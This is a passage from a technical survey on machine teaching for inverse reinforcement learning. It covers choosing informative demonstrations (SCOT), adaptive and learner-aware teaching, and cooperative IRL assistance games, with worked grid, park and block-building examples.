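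A teacher's behaviour also changes over time. At the fork where the grass route is longer, she crosses the permitted grass during her lesson and takes the pavement afterwards. An observer that assumes she is a beginner would rank her later walks above her earlier ones, which is correct because the pavement is quicker. But T-REX fits a ranking better when the difference in score is larger, so it can improve its fit by giving the grass a low reward. It may then learn the opposite of what she was trying to teach.

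## How a teacher chooses informative demonstrations

An expert going about her routine shows a learner only the choices that happen to come up. A teacher who knows the reward can decide which choices the learner sees. She can do this without giving up any reward by acting optimally in every demonstration and choosing only where each one starts.

### The machine-teaching problem

Machine learning turns data into a model. Machine teaching works backwards, from the model a teacher wants the learner to have to the smallest set of data that will produce it. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended this idea from classification to tasks that require a series of decisions. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later stated the problem formally for IRL:

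minimise the number of demonstrations in D, subject to w* · (μ* − μ̂) ≤ ε

The true reward is again a weighted sum of features, with weights w*. The learner infers weights from the demonstrations D and adopts the optimal policy for those weights. The discounted feature totals are μ* for the teacher's policy and μ̂ for the learner's, so the left side of the constraint is the learner's regret. The largest regret the teacher will accept is ε. She knows w* and the learner's algorithm, but she doesn't try to convey w* exactly, because many rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

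A teacher cannot feasibly try every possible set of demonstrations. On a grid of 81 squares with one optimal move per square, there are more than 10²⁴ sets of one-move demonstrations, and the teacher would have to run the learner's algorithm on each set.

Brown and Niekum avoid this search by using the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, the set of all rewards under which that policy is optimal. It is the feasible reward set for an optimal expert, written in terms of feature weights. For each state s, optimal action a and alternative b, it requires

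w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the feature total from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary in the space of weights, called a half-space. A demonstration supplies the inequalities only for the states it passes through, so it usually leaves more rewards possible than the whole policy would. The lesson is complete when the demonstrations leave only the rewards in the policy's own class.

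The starting point can decide how much a demonstration conveys. In an example by Brown and Niekum, a robot has to reach the top-left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. The top-middle square is grey, the rest are white, and γ is 0.9. From the top-right corner, the robot takes the long way round over white squares. After the common terms cancel, this shows that

(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × white ≥ grey

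Both rewards are negative or zero, so the penalty for a grey square must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A demonstration from the bottom-right corner shows only that grey is no better than white. A learner that saw only this demonstration could believe the two penalties are equal, and would then cut through the grey square when starting from the top right.

### Choosing where to start

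A park with ten entrances shows how much a teacher can save by choosing good starting points. From each entrance, a walker can cross the grass or take a longer pavement route. As in the earlier example with detours, the learner knows every reward except the penalty c for a step on the grass, whose true value is 2.

| Extra steps on the pavement | Number of entrances | Expert's route | What her route shows |
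|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Pavement | c is at least 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | Pavement | c is at least 1.71 |
| 3 | 1 | Grass | c is at most 2.44 |
| 4 | 3 | Grass | c is at most 3.10 |

The behavioural equivalence class contains every cost from 1.71 to 2.44. A robot that adopts any cost strictly inside this range takes the best route from every entrance. Demonstrations from just two entrances determine both ends of the range, so the teacher needs only those two.

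Now suppose the expert starts each walk at a random entrance. Two of the ten entrances are useful, so the learner waits five walks on average to see one of them. The other then has a 1/10 chance on each walk, which takes ten more on average, for a total of 15. To have a 95% chance of seeing both, the learner needs 35 walks. The walks from the other entrances are also optimal, but the learner can't learn anything from them that it wouldn't learn from the two useful ones.

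Cakmak and Lopes choose the demonstrations that most reduce uncertainty about the reward weights. As Brown and Niekum describe the method, it generates optimal demonstrations from every possible starting state and estimates the volume of weight space that would remain after adding each one. It makes this estimate by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfy the inequalities. It then adds the demonstration that leaves the smallest volume, and repeats until the volume falls below a threshold set by the user.

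The right threshold depends on the task. Suppose the learner in the park initially considers costs from 0 to 10. The method first picks the entrance with three extra steps, which leaves a range 2.44 wide. If the threshold were 3, the lesson would end there, and the learner could still believe that the grass has zero cost. A threshold of 0.5 would never be met, because even the complete lesson leaves a range 0.73 wide.

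Ties cause a different problem. If the pavement and the grass are equally good and the teacher shows both routes, the learner concludes that their values are exactly equal. The remaining rewards lie on a flat slice, with zero volume, through the space of weights. The method therefore calculates that no uncertainty is left, even if the learner has seen nothing about the flower bed.

Cakmak and Lopes also used their algorithm to write instructions for human teachers, and found in a user study that the instructions were useful.

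### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum replace the volume with a checklist. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. It finds the optimal policy and calculates the feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. It lists the half-spaces that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. It removes the redundant ones. To test a constraint, it drops the constraint and uses linear programming to look for weights that satisfy the others but violate this one. If there are none, the constraint is redundant.
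4. It generates optimal demonstrations from each starting state and records which of the remaining constraints each one supplies.
5. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most constraints still missing, until none are missing.

In the park, the third step reduces ten constraints to two, and the last step picks the two entrances that supply them. SCOT doesn't need to estimate volumes, set a threshold, or run the learner's algorithm for each possible lesson.

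Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids, each with 81 squares and eight features. Each demonstration was a single move. After each lesson, a learner inferred the most likely reward and used it to plan.

| Method | Moves shown | Regret | States with a wrong action | Time to plan the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
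| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random moves from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | None |

The volume method stopped too early, and its lessons left out constraints that the learner needed. Removing redundant constraints cut SCOT's lesson by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy. SCOT's advantage over random moves was smaller than the ten-entrance park would suggest. The random lessons were about as long as SCOT's and led to many more wrong actions, but most of those mistakes must have lost little reward, because the regret was only 0.015. The experiment doesn't show how many random moves would be needed to match SCOT.

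A complete lesson can also fail if the learner picks a reward on the boundary of the class. Brown and Niekum state that any reward in the class, apart from a constant one, gives the learner zero regret. But in their small grid, a reward of 0 for white squares and −1 for grey satisfies both constraints. Because white squares carry no penalty, a robot with this reward could wander over them forever without reaching the goal. The learner needs to avoid such ties between actions, for example by preferring rewards under which the demonstrated actions are strictly best.

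### How close the greedy choice comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum write that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but 1 − 1/e is the standard guarantee for covering as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations, which is a different problem. A short argument gives the right bound for each problem.

Suppose the shortest complete lesson has k demonstrations and there are n constraints. At any stage, those k demonstrations would together cover everything still missing, so at least one of them covers 1/k of it or more. SCOT picks a demonstration at least as good. After t picks, the number of constraints still missing is therefore at most

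n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ ≤ n e^(−t/k)

After k picks, SCOT has covered at least 1 − 1/e of the constraints, or about 63%. To finish the lesson, the number of uncovered constraints has to fall below one, which can take up to about k × ln n picks, so the guarantee for a complete lesson is logarithmic in n.

Even in a small problem, the greedy rule can choose twice as many demonstrations as necessary, whereas a factor of 1 − 1/e would allow at most 1.58 times the minimum. Suppose there are 30 constraints, and two demonstrations cover separate groups of 15. Four other demonstrations cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints, with no overlap among them, and each draws equally from the two groups. The greedy rule picks the 16 first. Seven constraints then remain in each group, so it picks the demonstration that covers 8, and it continues in the same way until it has used all four, although the two demonstrations of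 15 would have been enough.

A particular learner may need fewer demonstrations than the shortest complete cover contains. Suppose the learner in the park always assumes a cost just below the highest one still possible. After one demonstration from the entrance with three extra steps, it assumes a cost just under 2.44 and already takes the right route everywhere. SCOT would still select two demonstrations, because its selection has to work for whichever reward the learner chooses among those that satisfy the constraints.

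### Teachers who know the answer and learners who ask

A learner can also choose its own examples by asking what to do in particular states (active learning). *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) explains why a teacher can do better. A yes-or-no question gives the learner at most one bit of information on average, because the learner doesn't know the answer when it chooses the question and can at best divide the remaining possibilities in half. A teacher who knows the answer can choose an example that eliminates three quarters of them, which gives the learner two bits.

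Brown and Niekum used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that ask questions. On 100 random grids with ten features, they compared SCOT's demonstrations with three strategies for choosing questions. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure what to do ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about states where the learner risked a large loss did almost as well as SCOT. The benchmark is only approximate, since SCOT doesn't always find the shortest sequence of demonstrations.

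A learner can also benefit from knowing that someone chose the demonstrations for it. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm, BIO-IRL, is a pragmatic learner that looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and a good lesson:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product is the usual Boltzmann probability of the actions. For each candidate reward R, the learner runs SCOT to find the demonstrations a teacher would have given if R were the true reward. The gap measures how much these differ from the actual demonstrations in how closely they determine the policy. The parameter λ is the learner's confidence that it is being taught, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

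In the park with ten entrances, such a learner would notice if the first demonstration came from an entrance with one extra step. A teacher would choose that entrance only if it supplied a binding constraint, which it does when the cost is between 0.9 and 1.71. The learner would therefore favour this range, although the walk alone shows only that the cost is at least 0.9.

Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL with 50 random rewards on a simulated task in which a robot sorts balls into four bins. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. These were ideal conditions, because SCOT had generated the demonstrations and BIO-IRL assumed the teacher used SCOT.

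### Adapting the lesson to the learner's progress

SCOT plans the whole lesson in advance, whereas a driving instructor would watch for mistakes and choose the next exercise to correct them. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study teachers who adapt in this way. Their learner uses the maximum-causal-entropy model and adjusts its weights λ after each demonstration:

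λ_new = λ − η(μ_learner − μ_demo)

Like IRLEED's update, this one follows the gap between the expected and the demonstrated feature totals, and η sets its size.

Kamalaruban and colleagues design two teachers. The first knows the learner's current weights and update rule, so she calculates how each possible demonstration would change the weights and picks the one that brings them closest to a target. The second knows neither, so she tests the learner, estimates its policy from the results, and demonstrates the task where the true reward of the learner's behaviour differs most from that of her own.

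Suppose the learner in the park currently gives grass a weight of −1, the target is −2, and η is 1. The table shows the teacher's options at four entrances.

| Extra steps on the pavement | Expert's route | Learner's weight after the demonstration | Reward the learner now loses there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pavement | −1.26 | 0.52 |
| 1 | Pavement | −1.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 | Pavement | −1.59 | 0.17 |
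| 3 | Grass | −0.81 | 0.08 |

The fully informed teacher starts at the entrance with two extra steps, which moves the learner's weight furthest towards the target. The less informed teacher starts where the routes are equally long, because the learner's mistakes are worst there. Her choice is sensible, but it moves the weight less than half as far. The last row shows that even a perfect demonstration can make a learner's estimate less accurate. When an expert crosses the grass to avoid a long detour, this learner concludes that grass is less harmful than it is.

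For the fully informed teacher, Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner's expected reward within ε of the teacher's grows only with log(1/ε). Each demonstration removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target weights. If that fraction were one half, every ten demonstrations would shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

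The proof assumes that the learner's reward model can produce nearly the right behaviour, that the teacher knows weights that do so, and that she always has a demonstration that moves the learner in almost exactly the right direction. The last condition is extremely strict. With eight features, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error in direction must be less than 10⁻¹⁸. Real demonstrations come from a limited set of optimal routes, so few tasks would satisfy this condition. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that adaptive teaching is practical.

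In those experiments, a simulated driver learned to handle eight types of road. It could already avoid cars and stones but had to learn to stay off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and avoid a carpool lane. Both adaptive teachers brought the learner's weights to the target faster than a teacher that chose demonstrations randomly, and the fully informed one was fastest. On the road with the carpool lane, however, the less informed adaptive teacher reduced the learner's loss of reward faster because it concentrated on the roads where the learner was losing the most reward.

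She needed many tests to do this. After every five demonstrations, the learner took 200 test drives, five from each of the 40 starting points. This is easy for a simulated driver but would be impractical for most human learners, so the reduction in demonstrations overstates the reduction in effort.

### Learners with different features or constraints

The less informed teacher can also keep repeating demonstrations that the learner can't learn from. Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present. A learner that added up separate weights for the lane and the police couldn't represent this exception. Its loss on that road stayed large, so the teacher kept demonstrating that road, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. When the learner could also represent combinations of features, it again learned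 faster from this adaptive teacher than from the random one.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that can't observe some of the features that affect the reward. In its example, five squares in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square, and it tries to visit that square as often as the teacher does. The best policy is to go right and alternate between the last two squares, but the learner can't distinguish this from going left and staying on the two worst squares.

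The teacher can improve the worst-case outcome by demonstrating a worse policy. If she steps back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner has to stay near the middle, although it may choose the wrong side.

| Teacher's long-run behaviour | Teacher's average reward per step | Learner's average if it picks the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two best squares | 0.75 | −0.75 |
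| Between the middle square and its right neighbour | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The second teacher gives up reward to reduce the learner's worst possible loss, although the learner also earns less if it picks the correct side.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with teaching risk. With w* scaled to length 1, this risk is the length of the part of w* that the learner can't observe, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the learner matches everything it can observe, its reward differs from the teacher's by at most the teaching risk times the largest possible difference in feature totals. In the row of squares, the middle one has a reward of 0, so the learner can't observe anything that affects the reward, and the risk is 1.

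A teacher can reduce this risk by pointing out a missing feature to a person or adding a sensor to a robot. A sensor for the rightmost square reduces the risk to 0.77, while one for its neighbour reduces it only to 0.95. Although the risk is still 0.77 with the first sensor, the learner can copy the optimal policy perfectly, because no other policy visits the rightmost square as often. The bound can therefore be far too pessimistic, as Haug and colleagues also report from experiments on larger grids.

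Another teacher always adds the feature that reduces the risk most. In tests, her learners did much better than learners who received random features. Learners did slightly better still when the teacher simulated their next round of training for every feature, but this took far more computing time and required her to know the learner's algorithm. If she simulates a different algorithm, her predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate, because two policies that look the same to the learner can earn very different rewards.

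Other learners can observe everything but won't or can't copy it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot showing a vegetarian how to cook roast chicken. It also describes a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting a star and 0.9 for a plus, but the learner has a strict limit on how often it can go near certain green squares.

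Suppose, for simplicity, that all the stars are near green squares, so the learner can spend at most 10% of its time on them, and that travel takes no time. An unrestricted agent does best by spending all its time on stars. If the teacher demonstrates this policy, a learner that tries to match her totals for stars and pluses as closely as possible spends 10% of its time on stars. It collects no pluses, because the teacher collected none, and earns 0.1 per step. If the teacher instead spends 10% of her time on stars and 90% on pluses, the learner can copy her exactly and earns 0.91. This lowers her own reward by 0.09 per step during the demonstration and raises the learner's by 0.81.

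Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a teacher who knows the learner's constraints never gets a worse result by taking them into account. If she doesn't know them and gets no feedback from the learner, she generally can't do better than a teacher who ignores them.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Even a teacher who shares the learner's features can misjudge how the learner interprets evidence. SCOT assumes that the learner treats every demonstration as free of errors, and Brown and Niekum tested SCOT with a rationality parameter of 100, which is close to that assumption. A learner that allows for mistakes learns much less from the same demonstrations, because binding constraints often come from choices between actions of nearly equal value, where a mistake would lose little reward and is therefore likely.

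Suppose a learner in the park with ten entrances considers costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. If the learner assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, the two demonstrations SCOT chooses rule out every cost except 2. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the same demonstrations raise the probability of 2 from 25% to only 32%. The teacher would have to repeat the pair 20 times to raise it to 95%, so she will stop far too soon if she thinks the first pair is enough.

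Teachers can also be wrong about which mistakes a learner makes. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested lessons that targeted people's common misunderstandings of robots' policies. One group saw a wrong route based on errors from an earlier study, explained what was wrong and corrected the route. A second group predicted the robot's route and explained their reasoning, and a third only predicted the route.

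The study began with 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for a later test. Lesson type had no statistically significant effect on correct predictions or regret in either test. Narayan still concludes that wrong examples and explanations help people remember a policy, because those groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse. These differences weren't significant either. Each group started with only 12 to 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but it gives little reason to add wrong examples to a lesson.

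A teacher's beliefs about the learner can also become outdated, which Mirenzi and Admoni call teacher-model drift. In their main example, several family members teach a household robot to set a table. One of them may teach it where the mug goes without knowing that another already has.

Suppose a teacher believes that a learner is still considering eight equally likely rewards, but another teacher has already ruled out four of them. The first teacher chooses a demonstration that rules out six of the eight, expecting it to provide two bits of information. If those six include the four already ruled out, the learner goes from four rewards to two and gains only one bit.

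Mirenzi and Admoni let the learner correct the teacher's estimate of what the learner knows by reporting something it has learned. One type of report summarises the learner's average belief. The other uses the learner's model of what the teacher thinks it knows, and picks the statement that would correct the teacher's estimate the most. Both the lessons and the reports consist of pairs of arrangements with the better one marked, so the teacher uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. The table shows how many rounds simulated learners needed to learn a fairly accurate reward, for each feature the reward depended on.

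| Who chooses the examples | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 0.8 |
| Four alternating teachers without reports | 1.1 |
| Four alternating teachers with reports aimed at their errors | 0.95 |

Drift reduced the teachers' advantage over a learner that chose its own examples by more than a third, and the targeted reports recovered about half of that loss. Summaries of the learner's average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

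In a study with 101 people, each participant and a hidden simulated teacher took turns teaching a robot. The robot learned a more accurate reward when it gave targeted reports than when it gave only summaries or no reports, but the effects were small. In their own rounds, participants reduced the robot's regret more with targeted reports than without reports, but not significantly more than with summaries. The simulated teacher always knew exactly what the robot had learned, which a second family member wouldn't.

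## Teaching while working on a shared task

In the work described so far, the teacher gives a lesson and the learner uses it later. A person working alongside a robot often has no separate time for lessons, so everything she does both advances the task and shows the robot what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The paper calls this game cooperative IRL (CIRL), and many later papers call it an assistance game.

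### A game with one secret

A CIRL game is an MDP with two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. At the start, a parameter θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's.

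The robot shares the human's reward but not her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. In the earlier model, κ weighted the learner's belief against the task reward. This game gives no bonus for teaching, so the human teaches only when a better-informed robot will increase their shared reward.

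An optimal solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard in most games where two partners know different things, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In a CIRL game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees what both players see, so it doesn't know θ. At each step, it does three things:

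1. It gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ.
2. It sees which action the human takes when she applies the rule to the true θ.
3. It updates its belief about θ by Bayes' theorem.

This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the standard model for one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. It has one hidden state for each pair of world state and θ. The reduction also shows that the players can play optimally even if the robot remembers only its current belief about θ.

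The difficulty is the number of rules the coordinator must choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen where each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, which makes 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there are about 4.2 million.

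Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. At each step, their algorithm has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can calculate her best action for each recipe directly and search over only the robot's four actions. It can also replace her best action with a Boltzmann-rational choice, so she no longer has to act optimally. The smaller search made exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster to compute, but large POMDPs remain hard to solve.

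### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that an expert's behaviour may not be the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot expects an expert. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

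An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is optimal only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all her options are worth the same. A literal robot that sees two staples therefore concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

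Suppose θ is really 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but this raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. The expert's choice misleads the robot because she would make the same choice whether she slightly preferred staples or had no use for paperclips.

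The human should teach in this way whenever the robot's gain exceeds her loss. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. She is indifferent between the two when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

At this point, her loss and the robot's gain are both 0.11. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two limits she makes one of each, and outside them she acts like the expert.

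The robot has no reason to change its responses either. If it knows her rule and she makes one of each, it infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The mean is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.446, and making 90 staples is still its best response. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. A literal robot would make the same items, even though it would wrongly believe that θ was exactly 0.5 whenever it saw one of each.

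The benefit is large for some preferences but small on average. If all values of θ are equally likely, an expert and a literal robot together earn an average of 69, and teaching adds 0.27 because only 11% of the values lie between the limits. Teaching could not add much more, since telling the robot θ at the start would raise the 69 by only 0.28.

Teaching too often would lower the total. If the human made one of each for every θ between 1/3 and 2/3, the pair would earn 51 at θ = 0.4, instead of the 55.2 they would earn if the human made two staples.

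### Demonstrations that show more than the best route

In larger problems, calculating the best lesson exactly takes too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The human works out φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with her true weights θ. She then chooses the path τ, with feature totals φ(τ), that maximises

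φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first part is the reward she earns on the path. The second is a penalty for differing from what the robot expects, and η sets its weight.

Suppose she has ten time steps to divide between two places, one worth 1 per step and the other 0.8. The robot models her as making a separate Boltzmann-rational choice at each step, with β = 1. Someone who chose this way would spend an average of 5.5 steps at the better place and 4.5 at the other.

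| Steps at each place | Reward | Squared difference from the expected totals | Score with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 (expert) | 10.0 | 40.5 | 5.95 |
| 7 and 3 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 8.95 |
| 6 and 4 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 9.15 |
| 5 and 5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.95 |

In the instructive demonstration, the teacher spends six steps at the better place and four at the other. If the robot looks for the rewards that best explain this, it infers that they differ by 0.41 per step between the two places. That is twice the true difference, but after watching the expert, the robot would infer the largest difference its prior allows. The teacher deliberately imitates the pattern of a noisy demonstrator because the robot can infer the places' relative values from it.

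Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task. The human steered the robot from the middle of a map for half the available time. The robot, which used maximum-entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random starting point. The reward depended on either three or ten features, each strongest at one point on the map and weaker with distance. For each version, the researchers drew 500 random sets of reward weights and compared instructive and expert demonstrations on each set.

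The expert went straight to the point with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive path also visited other rewarding areas. It led to lower regret with both three and ten features, and to inferred rewards closer to the true ones. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). However, the human was played by a program that knew which algorithm the robot used, so the result shows that a well-informed teacher helps, but not how well people teach.

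A further test varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best path, and the human can't show it the difference. If the robot allows for some noise, the human can convey more about the reward, even though she doesn't make any mistakes.

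### Robots that influence what they see

The robot can also change what the human's behaviour reveals. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that commits to a policy before the human chooses hers. In one example, the robot opens doors in a maze without knowing where the human wants to go. Each choice of doors creates a different maze, and her route through it adds new constraints on what the reward could be.

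In the park, a robot that controlled the gates along the pavement could create the two- and three-step detours that narrow down the penalty for walking on the grass. The expert doesn't have to teach, or even know that the robot is learning, because the robot chooses the informative situations instead. In simulations, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that robots that chose their policies this way estimated the reward much better than standard IRL. But closing a gate to learn more may slow the human down, so the robot also has to weigh information against reward.

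### Agreeing on what an action means

The optimal solution to a CIRL game assumes the players can agree on a plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't feasible with real people. The human and the robot have to find compatible policies separately, and there may be more than one compatible pair.

The office-supply game has a second equilibrium, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A human who values only staples then makes two paperclips, which are worthless to her, and receives 90 staples. She would get 92 under the usual convention, but neither player can improve the result by switching alone. If she makes two staples while the robot still follows the reversed convention, she gets only those two.

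Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give a similar example with red and blue buttons. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the red object" if both sides understand it that way. They expect people to settle on the more obvious pairing, but their algorithm doesn't explain how people do so.

Fisac and colleagues model a human who teaches imperfectly. She chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on their values, which account for how the robot will respond. The robot's response depends on its belief about θ, which depends on how likely she was to take that action under each θ. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, looking for choice probabilities and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

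In one test in a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps her make soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't make this inference, and the meal fails.

The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one of four recipes.

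| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped little when the human acted almost at random, because her signals were then unreliable too. When she acted less randomly, at β = 5, teaching more than doubled the success rate. The robot always had the correct model of the human, including her β, so these figures are close to a best case for pragmatic learning.

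Players who meet repeatedly could also develop a convention through experience. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human has a new preference, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward they earned. With the paper's learning algorithms, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

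In this method, the human computes a good plan for both players and rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to learn what her actions mean and adapt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

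The algorithms apply to fewer situations than ordinary IRL does. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, which an IRL learner never does, and the human has to follow an algorithm too. The guarantee also requires that the human's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

### A limit on what a literal robot can believe

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a human with only one chance to convey what she wants may be unable to correct a literal robot. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places the third, and then the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team earns 1 for each correct block and loses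 1 for each wrong one.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal robot assumes that the human acts like an expert who is building alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would always place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, both positions would be equally good, and she would choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, Bayes' theorem gives

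P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

No action can make the robot believe in the wide shape more strongly than this. The same calculation gave 2/3 for the literal walker's first walk on the pavement, where b was 1/2. The walker could add evidence by taking more walks, but the builder has only one block. A more rational expert wouldn't raise the limit, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

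After the human places her block at the side, the robot does the same only if it considers the wide shape more likely than the tall one. This requires 2b / (1 + b) > 1/2, so b must be above 1/3. Suppose the human wants the wide shape and b is 0.2. They will build the tall shape wherever she places her block. If she places it at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it places its own block on top. If she places it on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and places its own at the side.

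More generally, suppose there are two possible goals. An expert with the human's true goal would choose evenly among k actions, and an expert with the other goal would choose evenly among m actions that include all k. Seeing any of the k actions changes the robot's probability for the true goal from b to mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). This is always below 1, and if k = m it equals b, so the robot learns nothing about the goal.

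### Resolving the goal in one step

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove this limit by having the robot reason through four levels:

1. An expert human ignores the robot and builds whatever she wants.
2. A literal robot assumes it is watching that expert. It usually chooses the better response but sometimes makes a mistake, following a Boltzmann rule.
3. A teaching human anticipates the literal robot's response and chooses the block that leads to the best result for the team.
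4. A pragmatic robot assumes it is watching the teaching human, works out what she wants, and chooses the best response.

Of the four players, only the last robot is real, and it imagines the other three to interpret the real human's action. The table shows the teaching human's calculations for b = 0.2 and a literal robot with β = 1.

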